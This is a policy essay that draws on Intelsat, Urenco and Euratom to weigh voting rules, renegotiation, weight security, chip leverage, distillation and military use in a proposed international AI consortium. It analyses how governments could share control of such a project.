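Vetoes do the most harm when time matters, because a member content with the status quo can win by waiting. Euratom's six governments spent 22 months arguing over a draft agreement to work with the Americans on ORGEL, and by then the American project was over.

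Intelsat's first rules limited what members could gain by delaying decisions or boycotting meetings. After 60 days, a decision on the basic global system needed fewer votes. Under Article V of the 1964 agreement in the UK Treaty Series, the committee could meet if the members present together had at least 8.5 votes more than the largest member alone. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them, so at the original shares they and the United States could hold a meeting without any Europeans.

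Unanimity is also harder to reach with more members. Suppose the United States makes a proposal and each partner has an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing. Under a unanimity rule, the proposal passes 81 per cent of the time with two partners, the number each Urenco member has, and 43 per cent of the time with the eight in MacAskill's design. If it needs only five of the eight, as under his founders' rule, it passes more than 99 per cent of the time. Real allies influence one another and bargain, so the true difference would be smaller.

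But Intelsat's committee made most of its decisions unanimously, so its speed did not come from outvoting dissenters. The 60-day rule probably helped by giving reluctant members a reason to settle.

Weighted votes also made the United States more willing to join. According to Forethought, within a month of the 1962 act American officials had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks, partly because they expected demands for one vote per country. Urenco's members accepted equal votes on important matters, but none of them had a commercial lead to protect. No clear leader in the three cases began by giving every follower a veto.

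Unanimity also makes the rules hard to change. Article XIII of the Almelo treaty (UK Treaty Series) allows an amendment only if every government accepts it. A dissatisfied member could threaten to leave, but Bannink writes that, according to the prevailing opinion, one departure would have ended the treaty for everyone.

Each voting system depended on particular conditions. Intelsat could tie votes to telephone traffic because members could count it, and countries that used the system more also paid more. The 52 per cent American share in MacAskill's proposal would be set by bargaining and would not fall as other members used the models more. A consortium could instead base votes on use of its computers, but members might then run pointless jobs to gain votes. Urenco could work by unanimity because it had three roughly equal partners and a company that handled daily business without asking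 them.

An AI consortium could choose a different rule for each kind of decision, depending on what should happen if members disagree. A simple majority should be enough to approve security repairs. Releasing model weights is irreversible, so the weights should stay private unless members broadly agree to release them. For a large training run, the consortium could adapt Intelsat's 60-day rule by letting any three founders impose a 60-day delay and requiring more votes to extend it. This would give members time to examine the risks without giving any one of them a permanent veto.

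### Who gains from renegotiating later?

The bargain of 1964 rested on a forecast about the American lead:

1. The United States had the best technology and all the rockets in the West, so it could insist on control at the start.
2. Early decisions, such as which orbit to use, would shape the system for years, so early control was especially valuable.
3. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink.
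4. The partners could therefore expect better terms if they negotiated again later.
5. By promising new talks, the United States gave up later influence that it valued less, and its partners gained something worth waiting for.

In February 1964 the US State Department correctly predicted that Europe was at least several years from launching a communications satellite on its own rocket, and many years from a competing system. Forethought's chronology dates Europe's first communications satellite to 1974 and its first launcher to 1979. Europe was still well behind in 1971, but it was catching up.

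*Satellite communications* (Wasserman, 1979) offers another explanation for why control loosened. It argues that in the 1960s the dominant governments and telephone companies developed satellites fast enough to keep rivals out, but limited what the satellites could do in order to protect their other interests. By 1971 this policy had largely succeeded, and satellites mattered less politically to these governments and companies, so they could relax their control. If Wasserman is right, an expected decline in the American lead would not be enough to repeat the bargain with AI. The leader would also have to care less about controlling the technology over time, which seems unlikely for AGI.

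The third premise fails if AI speeds up AI research. The leader could use its best models to build better ones before anyone else had access to them. A follower might stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grew, because each month would bring more progress than the last.

The table shows how far ahead the leader's algorithms would be if the follower's delay stayed constant. The last row uses MacAskill's example of an intelligence explosion, and the other two are for comparison.

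| Yearly gain in efficiency | Follower 3 months behind | Follower 6 months behind | Follower 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 100-fold | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 100,000-fold | 18 times | 316 times | 100,000 times |

These figures cover only algorithmic efficiency. A leader could still run short of chips, and spies or published research could help followers catch up sooner.

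Evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese companies are only months behind the American leaders, so the United States cannot count on a long lead over its main rival. America's allies are much further behind, since the European laboratory launched in December 2026 is far too small to match the leading companies.

The cost of catching up is also rising. MacAskill writes in his note for Forethought that governments might find it politically difficult to put $1 trillion into a single project, let alone $10 trillion. If the cost keeps rising, a coalition that waits may no longer be able to afford a project larger than the private ones.

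Forethought's study of Intelsat notes that the United States might be less willing to trade away later influence if its lead were growing. That is plausible if the United States has to promise a smaller role. But a leader that expects to grow stronger could readily promise new talks, since it would have more bargaining power by then. In 1964 the partners got a promise of talks and some general principles for the permanent terms, such as protection for their investments and a chance for every member to contribute to general policy. The principles did not fix anyone's share of the votes, and the old terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them. The partners could accept this because their bargaining position was improving. If the leader's advantage were growing instead, the same promise would be worth much less to its partners.

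MacAskill's timetable makes this problem worse because his interim terms could last until five years after the project developed AGI, when the United States might be at its strongest. Intelsat's committee had to recommend permanent terms within a year of the first global system starting operation, and no later than January 1969.

Followers who expect the lead to grow should therefore try to write the later terms into the first treaty. The treaty could reduce the American voting share on fixed dates, much as COMSAT's management contract ended on a fixed date. It could also bar new training runs if members missed the deadline for a permanent agreement, so that the leader could not benefit from delay.

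Specific events could also trigger reviews. Under Article VI of Intelsat's 1964 agreement, if total contributions would exceed $300 million, the members had to hold a special conference before the committee could decide. An AI treaty could require a similar conference before any training run above a certain size, or before the project used a model to automate most of its own research.

A leader confident of pulling ahead would probably resist these terms, but it might accept some if it was unsure of its lead or needed its partners' chips and money. Forethought also suggests that allies might join on unfavourable terms, because even a small share of AGI's benefits could be enormous. The allies would still need some assurance that the leader would hand over that share once it no longer needed them.

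### What votes are worth when a company runs the system

American officials knew how valuable COMSAT's role as Intelsat's manager was. In papers for the 1969 conference, they listed among their aims "the maximum degree of U.S. control of and through the Manager", as far as this was compatible with the partners' views and Intelsat's international reputation. They considered trading the American veto for a promise that COMSAT would remain manager.

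The officials were also willing to let Intelsat's board choose the manager. They expected it to choose COMSAT anyway, because almost every member that had made a proposal accepted that only COMSAT could do the technical work. The right to choose a manager gives a board little control if only one candidate can do the job.

COMSAT, the US company that managed Intelsat, acted for it in contracts to lease and operate tracking facilities in Italy and Australia, according to *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). An AI consortium could likewise put data centres in several countries and still leave one company running them all.

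The manager also had to obey American law. Swiss and French representatives wanted to stop national regulators from interfering with projects that Intelsat had already approved, as had happened with its third series of satellites. American officials saw that the problem could return if the United States lost its veto, because the board could approve a purchase and American regulators might still refuse to let COMSAT take part. They thought a treaty might settle the matter but left it for further study. A consortium that hired an American AI company would face the same problem, because a court order or export rule could prevent the company from carrying out the members' decision.

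Votes gave Intelsat's members some power over COMSAT. COMSAT needed the committee's approval for large contracts and launches, and it needed the members' money. The members could therefore stop a satellite before anyone built it.

An AI company might need similar approval and funding to start a training run. Once it had trained a model, it would have the weights, the computers and the staff who knew how to use them. Members could vote to restrict the model, but the restriction would take effect only if the company complied or a government forced it to. Votes on training therefore give members more control than votes on finished models, although MacAskill's list of major decisions includes deployment but not the start of training.

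Officials in 1968 considered making COMSAT more accountable by having an international secretariat independently appraise its work for the board, or by separating the part of COMSAT that represented the United States from the part that managed the satellites. An AI consortium could go further by placing its own engineers inside the operating company and hiring a second company able to take over. That would cost more and create more opportunities for leaks, but members could then credibly threaten to replace the first company.

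### A phased handover or shared controls

Intelsat phased the handover, which gave it six years to build its own expertise before COMSAT's contract ended. COMSAT never found a comparable role. According to Whalen's *Aerosat, A Case Study of Failure*, COMSAT tried unsuccessfully for three decades to become more than Intelsat's monopoly sales agent in the United States.

In six years, the company could train several generations of AI models before it gave up control. If it expected to lose control as COMSAT did, it would also have a reason to keep its best people and methods out of the project. A consortium could offer the company a share of later profits and take over security and testing first, since the consortium's own staff might learn these more quickly than how to train a frontier model.

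MacAskill proposes instead to divide physical control from the beginning by splitting the encrypted weights among the founders. The project could do this with a standard cryptographic method, encrypting the weights with a secret key and dividing the key into nine pieces, one for each founder. Any six pieces would reconstruct the key, but five would reveal nothing about it. Four founders could therefore keep a stored model locked by refusing to hand over their pieces.

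This works less well once the model is running, because the computers need the weights in usable form. Whoever controls the computers might then be able to copy the weights. Special hardware could make copying harder, but the members would have to trust whoever designed and installed it.

If each founder could use the kill switches alone to shut down the data centres, the project would need the continuing consent of all nine governments, even though the United States held most of the votes. New Zealand, for example, could stop a training run that all the other members supported. If several founders had to act together, accidents and blackmail would be less likely, but the United States would have more time to seize the data centres on its own territory. A kill switch also can't destroy a copy of the weights that someone has already moved elsewhere.

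Shared controls let members stop the project but do not give them the expertise to run it. A phased handover builds that expertise slowly and leaves members exposed in the early years. A consortium would therefore need both, starting with shared controls and training its own staff from the first day. Neither would fully protect the other members if the United States had already copied the weights and was willing to break the treaty.

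### What the other members could withhold

Members have leverage only while the leader needs something from them. The United States needed other countries to approve radio frequencies for satellite communications, but they did so at the 1963 conference and lost that leverage before the bargaining over Intelsat began.

Ground stations gave members more lasting power, because members could own and operate the stations on their own territory, and the United States needed those stations for as long as the system ran.

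Chips are more like the frequencies, because they keep working in American data centres after the countries that helped make them have fallen out with the United States. Forethought calls the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch company ASML currently irreplaceable, but warns that this could change if the United States developed its own industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI.

ASML's leverage is less direct than TSMC's, because it sells machines to chipmakers rather than chips to AI companies. If the Dutch government stopped exports of new machines, chipmakers could keep using their existing ones for as long as they could maintain them. The ban would limit future production and hurt chipmakers everywhere, including those in other allied countries. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not among the founding members in MacAskill's proposal, so they could not count on its help in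 pressuring Washington.

Even so, a ban could hurt an AI company that was expanding quickly. If the company tripled its stock of chips every year, two-thirds of the chips it had at the end of a year would be less than a year old. Losing access to new chips would soon leave it far behind its plans.

An intelligence explosion could make the allies' threats to use this leverage more credible, as MacAskill argues. But if better algorithms made existing chips vastly more productive, withholding new ones would do less damage, so the allies' leverage might be weakening just when they were most willing to use it.

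MacAskill also suggests that chip-making countries could threaten to supply China instead. Carrying out this threat would be dangerous, since it could strengthen a country that many of them also see as a rival. Offers may work better. In return for a say in the project, the allies could guarantee the United States first access to advanced chips and encourage ASML and TSMC to expand production.

Specialist staff are another source of leverage, though governments have less control over them. Forethought notes that not all the leading researchers are American. Other governments could therefore try to ban their citizens from working on American projects. But researchers who already live in the United States could ignore such a ban or change citizenship, and their refusal to work would matter less if AI took over more of the research.

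Allies would have more bargaining power if they acted together, as the Europeans did in 1964. The United States could find it easier to replace one supplier or win over one government than to deal with several at once. Forethought points out that a more equal balance of power could also slow the negotiations, because allies would have more reason to hold out for a better deal.

The chip-making countries could also keep their leverage for longer by delivering chips or machines in batches. They would release each batch only after the project had met its latest obligations, such as giving members' engineers access to a data centre or reducing the American share of the votes on schedule. The United States would then need their cooperation repeatedly, as it had needed foreign ground stations for Intelsat. It could stockpile chips between deliveries, so each batch would have to be small enough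 that it would still need the next one.

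## Technology access, exclusivity and military use: what could carry over to AI

A country that could build frontier models itself would need a joint project much less. The partners' votes and chips therefore matter most while the leader keeps the know-how to itself. Intelsat shared its research results with its members. The governments behind Urenco instead came to supply finished centrifuges while keeping the design secret.

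### Shared inventions and sealed machines

Intelsat's 1971 operating agreement, printed with the main treaty in the United Nations Treaty Series, set rules for using inventions and technical information from Intelsat's research and development contracts. Members and companies in their countries could use them free of charge for Intelsat's satellites and the ground stations that worked with those satellites. For any other purpose, such as a regional satellite, they had to agree on fair terms with the owner. The contractor normally kept ownership, so it could still profit from its work elsewhere.

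These rights had limits. The Board could relax the sharing rules in exceptional cases. Forethought notes that American arms-export rules also made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes. Companies with the right to use an invention still needed engineers and a factory to make use of it.

When the French company Areva bought half of ETC, which makes Urenco's centrifuges, it received only a licence to use the technology. ETC remained the sole owner, according to Pintat (2005), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, a report to the French Senate. Areva also had to pay a royalty based on the capacity of the machines delivered. ETC promised the information needed to design, build and run the French plant, so the secrecy applies more to the centrifuge than to the plant.

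The Cardiff treaty requires the governments to help ETC, the centrifuge maker, obtain any centrifuge technology developed at a plant that uses its machines.

AI companies already sell access in a similar way. A customer sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the company's computers, and the customer receives only the answer, not the model's weights. A joint project could give most of its members this kind of access.

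Access through an interface would leave members more dependent than the enrichment companies that buy ETC's centrifuges. A centrifuge stands in the buyer's own plant and keeps spinning if the supplier refuses further orders, whereas a company can close an interface in seconds. A closer equivalent to the centrifuge would be sealed computers in each member's territory, holding encrypted weights that local staff could run but not read. Members would then have a more secure supply, but the project would have to protect the weights, its most valuable secret, in many more places.

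### Copying weights is easier than building centrifuges

Black-box supply has worked for centrifuges partly because a stolen design is not enough to build them. The thief must still find special materials, make precise parts and assemble thousands of machines, and Pakistan needed an industrial programme to do this with what Khan took. The work takes years, which gives export-control authorities and intelligence agencies more chances to intervene.

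Building a centrifuge plant takes a long time even when the maker helps the buyer. Areva and Urenco signed their industrial agreement in November 2003. Pintat's report gives a French timetable of construction from 2006, first production in 2008 and full capacity in 2016. Centrifuges accounted for more than half of the roughly €3 billion cost.

Model weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. The thief gets the finished model, the owner may not notice, and further copies cost almost nothing. The one remaining obstacle is that the thief needs chips to run the model, especially for many users at once, though far fewer than the owner used to train it.

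The rules for protecting centrifuge secrets are a minimum for protecting model weights. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012), the Paris treaty on American plants, requires both a national clearance and specific approval for each person who sees the transferred secrets. The secrets can travel only by diplomatic bag, approved encryption or another agreed secure route. Hibbs and Rengifo describe a security working group that reports to the four governments and regularly discusses information security with ETC's managers. An AI project could copy these arrangements, but it would also have to defend computers that run all day and are connected to other computers.

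One useful defence against theft of a model's weights is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At one megabit a second, a terabyte would take about three months to copy out, which gives guards time to notice. But a popular model that gives a billion 500-word answers a day would send out about three terabytes of text daily, and a thief could hide the weights in that traffic. The limit works best for a model that only the project's own researchers use, which may well be the most capable one.

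Methods are even harder to keep secret, because people carry them in their heads. Hatz reports that Toby Ord concluded from the Manhattan Project that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would not stop an AI project's key ideas from leaking, which would leave rivals close behind. Leaked ideas do less immediate damage than leaked weights, because a rival must still pay for the training run.

### Learning from a model's answers

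A customer can also copy some of a model's ability without breaking in. In a technique called distillation, the customer asks the model many questions and trains another model to give similar answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its own R1 model. A customer could collect examples from someone else's model in much the same way.

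Enriched uranium reveals little about the centrifuge that produced it, and nobody can build a rotor by studying reactor fuel. But customers who pay for an AI model's answers can use them to train an imitation of the model.

To imitate a model, the copier needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough chips to train it, and the result usually falls short of the original across the full range of tasks. The owner can hide the model's intermediate reasoning, cap the number of requests and look for customers who ask suspiciously systematic questions. These measures would be awkward in a joint project, because a member government with a national laboratory would have a strong motive to copy and a good excuse for heavy use.

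The Paris treaty's limit to peaceful use covers the centrifuge technology, the enriched uranium made with it, and any further nuclear material made using that uranium. An AI treaty could likewise extend its obligations to any model trained on the joint model's answers, and to any model trained on that second model's answers. Enforcement would be much harder, because inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but they can't measure how much of a model's skill came from another model's text. They would need access to training records, which a cheating member could falsify.

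An AI project could combine the two approaches, applying Intelsat's terms to software tools, tests and research findings, and Urenco's secrecy to the model weights. Members could use the shared material freely within the project and license it for other purposes. Some safety research would be hard to share this way, however. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

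### Which ban on rivals lasted?

Intelsat, Urenco and Euratom all restricted what members could do outside the joint arrangement, but the restrictions differed in how clear they were and in what happened to members that ignored them.

| Restriction | Clarity | Sanction | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat: avoid "significant economic harm" from separate systems | Low, since nobody defined the term | None for ignoring a finding | Intelsat loosened it in 1990 and became private in 2001 |
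| Almelo: no commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the partnership | High for civil plants | None stated, and any member can block arbitration on security grounds | Still in force |
| Euratom: the Supply Agency must conclude fuel contracts | High, with exceptions for processing and some imports | A contract that bypasses the Agency is invalid | Still in force, though buyers do most of the negotiating |

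The Almelo ban has lasted best in practice. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records no withdrawal from the *Agreement on collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge* by any of its three members in more than 50 years.

Clear wording helped, but the ban was also easy to obey because members could still use other enrichment methods and the joint company was their best source of centrifuges. France's experience also suggests that a country without a competitive alternative gives up little by promising to do its research through the partnership. France spent years developing laser enrichment, until independent experts concluded in July 2000 that the method would not be competitive in time to replace its old plant. The European Commission's *Areva/Urenco/ETC JV* (2004) quotes Areva's view that joining Urenco was "by far the most economic, the least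 risky and the quickest solution".

Intelsat's members had much more to gain by using satellite systems outside the organization. European telephone companies wanted their own satellites and American firms wanted to serve the busy Atlantic routes, so a vague test with no penalty for failing it was unlikely to restrain them for long.

Euratom had the most practical sanction: contracts were invalid unless the Agency approved them. A company that needs an enforceable contract therefore has a reason to submit it, even if no inspector ever visits. The French atomic energy commission still traded in secret with willing partners in the 1960s. An AI treaty could likewise make unapproved contracts for large amounts of computing power invalid, but a company that owned its data centres would not need such a contract.

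### What a ban on outside training would need

A ban on large training runs outside a joint AI project would tempt members to cheat more than the Almelo rule did, because they could expect large profits and military advantages from breaking it. The ban would need a measurable limit, a way to detect violations, and a penalty that did not depend on a new vote by the violator's allies.

Computing power provides a measurable limit. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 would take nine and a half months to reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ operations. At 700 watts each, they would draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site using that much power would be much easier to find than the small centrifuge plant that worried American officials in 1960, which needed only four megawatts.

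Better methods would erode this advantage. If training became three times as efficient every year, after three years the same result would take a twenty-seventh of the computing power. About 3,000 chips could then complete the training in a year, using roughly two megawatts. The project would have to keep lowering its limit, and amending a treaty with every member's agreement, as the Treaty of Almelo requires, would be too slow. The members could instead let a technical board lower the limit by majority vote, subject to appeal.

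The rule would also have to define a single training run. A company could train a model in several stages, each below the limit, or start from a model that someone else had trained. Counting all the computing power behind a finished model would cover both cases, but it would require reliable records from every stage. A model distilled from the joint project's answers would pose another problem, because much of the work behind it would have taken place inside the project.

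Inspectors would have to tell training apart from ordinary use, since the same chips can do both, and they would have to inspect private companies. The Cardiff treaty deals with companies better than Almelo did. It obliges the governments to make sure that Urenco and Areva, too, offer any new commercial centrifuge research to ETC before pursuing it elsewhere. An AI ban would also need to bind companies, through national laws that penalize them and their directors for violations.

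Penalizing governments is the hardest part. The United States could once penalize governments that set up a separate satellite system by refusing to launch its satellites, and this worked until Europe had its own rocket. Withholding new chips might work similarly against a member that could not make them. Against the United States, partners could only make the weaker threat of withholding chip-making machines.

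Hatz describes a much harsher idea from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which rival powers threaten to sabotage one another's data centres to deter any of them from seizing a decisive lead in AI. Such threats might restrain enemies, but they would probably destroy the trust that allies need to run a shared project.

### Would a chip agency do better than Euratom's?

Euratom's Supply Agency had a monopoly on distributing nuclear fuel, but fuel turned out to be plentiful and buyers found their own. Because advanced chips are scarce, an agency with priority access to them would have something to distribute from the start, and small members would have good reason to support it.

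The chip supply chain is narrow enough to control because it depends on TSMC and ASML. Hatz finds that several proposals treat chips as the counterpart of nuclear material. One of them, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", would have states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries that refuse to take part. Critics say such clubs risk widening the gap between rich and poor countries, a complaint also made about the nuclear system.

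Scarcity, however, would strengthen political resistance. France defied the Supply Agency when fuel was easy to buy, and a government would lose far more by handing over chips that its own companies wanted. Forethought points out that private companies own almost all of these chips. A right of first call would therefore take something valuable from American firms in particular, which would fight it in Congress and the courts.

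An agency would also need a better rule for shortages than the one in the Euratom treaty, which divides scarce material in proportion to orders and so rewards users who ask for more than they need. For example, if three members need 100,000 chips between them and the agency has 60,000, a member could increase its share by inflating its order.

| Member | Chips needed | Chips received if all order honestly | Chips received if A doubles its order |
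|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 36,000 | 45,000 |
| B | 30,000 | 18,000 | 11,250 |
| C | 10,000 | 6,000 | 3,750 |

A gains 9,000 chips by exaggerating its needs, at the expense of B and C, which would then exaggerate too. Under the Cardiff treaty, Urenco and Orano may each have as many centrifuges as they certify they need. This rule can work because ETC makes centrifuges to order for two customers, which must pay for them. It would fail if two hundred laboratories certified their needs for a product in short supply.

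Charging for capacity would discourage false orders but favour the richest members. The agency could reserve part of its capacity for each member and auction the rest, with a ban on resale. It would do better to distribute computing time than chips, because computing time, unlike nuclear fuel, can't be stored for later use. A central operator could immediately reassign idle capacity to another laboratory, and could see roughly how much computing each project was using.

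The members could instead own a chip supplier jointly, as Urenco and Orano own ETC. One owner could then hold back production to hurt another. Under the deal the European Commission described, each side's directors can veto ETC's budget and business plan. The Commission approved the deal only after the companies made commitments, and Pintat's report says the Commission was satisfied that they would decide separately how much enrichment capacity to add. A chip venture would need similar protection, plus a duty to expand when orders exceeded supply.

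Members would probably use a chip agency much more than Euratom's members used theirs, but they would also be more likely to break its rules. The agency would have a better chance of succeeding if it began with computing power that members bought together, because no company would have to give anything up. It should also keep the authority to approve large purchases after the shortage ended. Euratom's Agency used that authority against Russian imports decades after its system for sharing out fuel had fallen out of use.

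### Separate satellites, separate plants

All three arrangements allowed for some members' defence programmes. Intelsat's treaty exempted national security satellites, the Euratom treaty exempted material set aside for defence, and the Almelo treaty restricted the joint companies but did not ban a separate British military plant. Governments could accept these exemptions because military work used different equipment.

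The Intelsat treaty did not apply to separate satellites "solely for national security purposes", according to the text in *Article XIV*, from the Japanese space agency JAXA. A military satellite that also carried commercial calls would have lost this exemption.

Intelsat did not fully separate civilian from military use. Its treaty barred it from providing specialized services, such as navigation, for military purposes, but placed no such limit on ordinary telephone circuits. Forethought reports that the US Defense Department wanted to use the civilian network for everything except classified communications. Partners had little reason to object, because carrying military telephone calls did not turn the satellites into weapons.

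Inspectors could measure another kind of boundary for uranium, such as the enrichment limits on the French and German plants, because bomb material is more highly enriched than power-station fuel.

A general AI model has no built-in boundary between civil and military use. The same weights could help a company fix its software and help an army find flaws in an enemy's. Forethought expects AGI to matter for intelligence analysis, strategic decisions, cyber operations, drones and military research. Measuring the model would not show whether it was for civil or military work, because that depends only on its users and their instructions.

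Partners in a joint AI model would also find it harder to distance themselves from an ally's military use of it, because they would have paid for its training and voted on its values. When Britain asked Urenco to help with submarine fuel in 2026, the Dutch foreign minister, Berendsen, declined in a letter to comment further on the British defence programme, which he could treat as another country's business.

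### Could a joint model serve both uses?

Forethought accepts that military uses would make the United States less willing to share the technology, and that sharing might also be legally difficult. It still thinks a joint project is feasible if the membership is small, such as the Five Eyes countries, or if a wider group gets more limited access.

A small group would reduce the risk of leaks and make agreement on military use more likely. But a project limited to the Five Eyes would exclude the four chip-making countries in MacAskill's design. Those countries might accept second-class access in return for money or security guarantees. If they refused, the project would lose much of its leverage over the chip supply.

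Another possible answer is monitoring, which Forethought suggests AI itself might do. If every request passed through the project's computers, an automated system could refuse military tasks or report them. It would catch obvious cases, such as targeting, more easily than research with both civil and military value. Armed forces would refuse to let allies read their secret requests. The system could report only the number and general type of these requests, but members would then have to trust whoever designed and tested the system.

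A third solution, suggested by the older treaties, is to create separate military versions of the joint model. Each entitled member would copy the model at an agreed date and adapt it on its own classified computers. The member would report how much computing power it used, but not the purpose, and that power would count towards the limit on outside training. This would restore some of the physical separation that made the older exemptions workable.

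But the military version would begin with nearly all the abilities that the partners had paid for, whereas a separate military satellite took nothing from Intelsat. A copy on a national computer would also be outside the project's control, and its owner could use it to train a rival model. Britain has a similar freedom under the arrangements described by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, which allow it to withdraw military uranium from international safeguards. The members would also have to decide who was entitled to a copy. Equal rights would give every partner a powerful military tool, but if only the United States had the right, the other partners would be subsidising its armed forces.

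A ban on all military use would avoid these problems, and large powers have accepted such limits before. The Paris treaty allows ETC's technology in new American plants only for "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". France promised not to use its new centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium for weapons. Both countries gave up little by accepting these limits, because France had already stopped producing material for weapons and the United States remained free to build enrichment plants for its armed forces with its own technology.

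The United States would probably insist on a similar freedom in AI. If its armed forces could not use the joint model, they would want to train another of comparable ability, which a ban on rival training runs would be meant to prevent.
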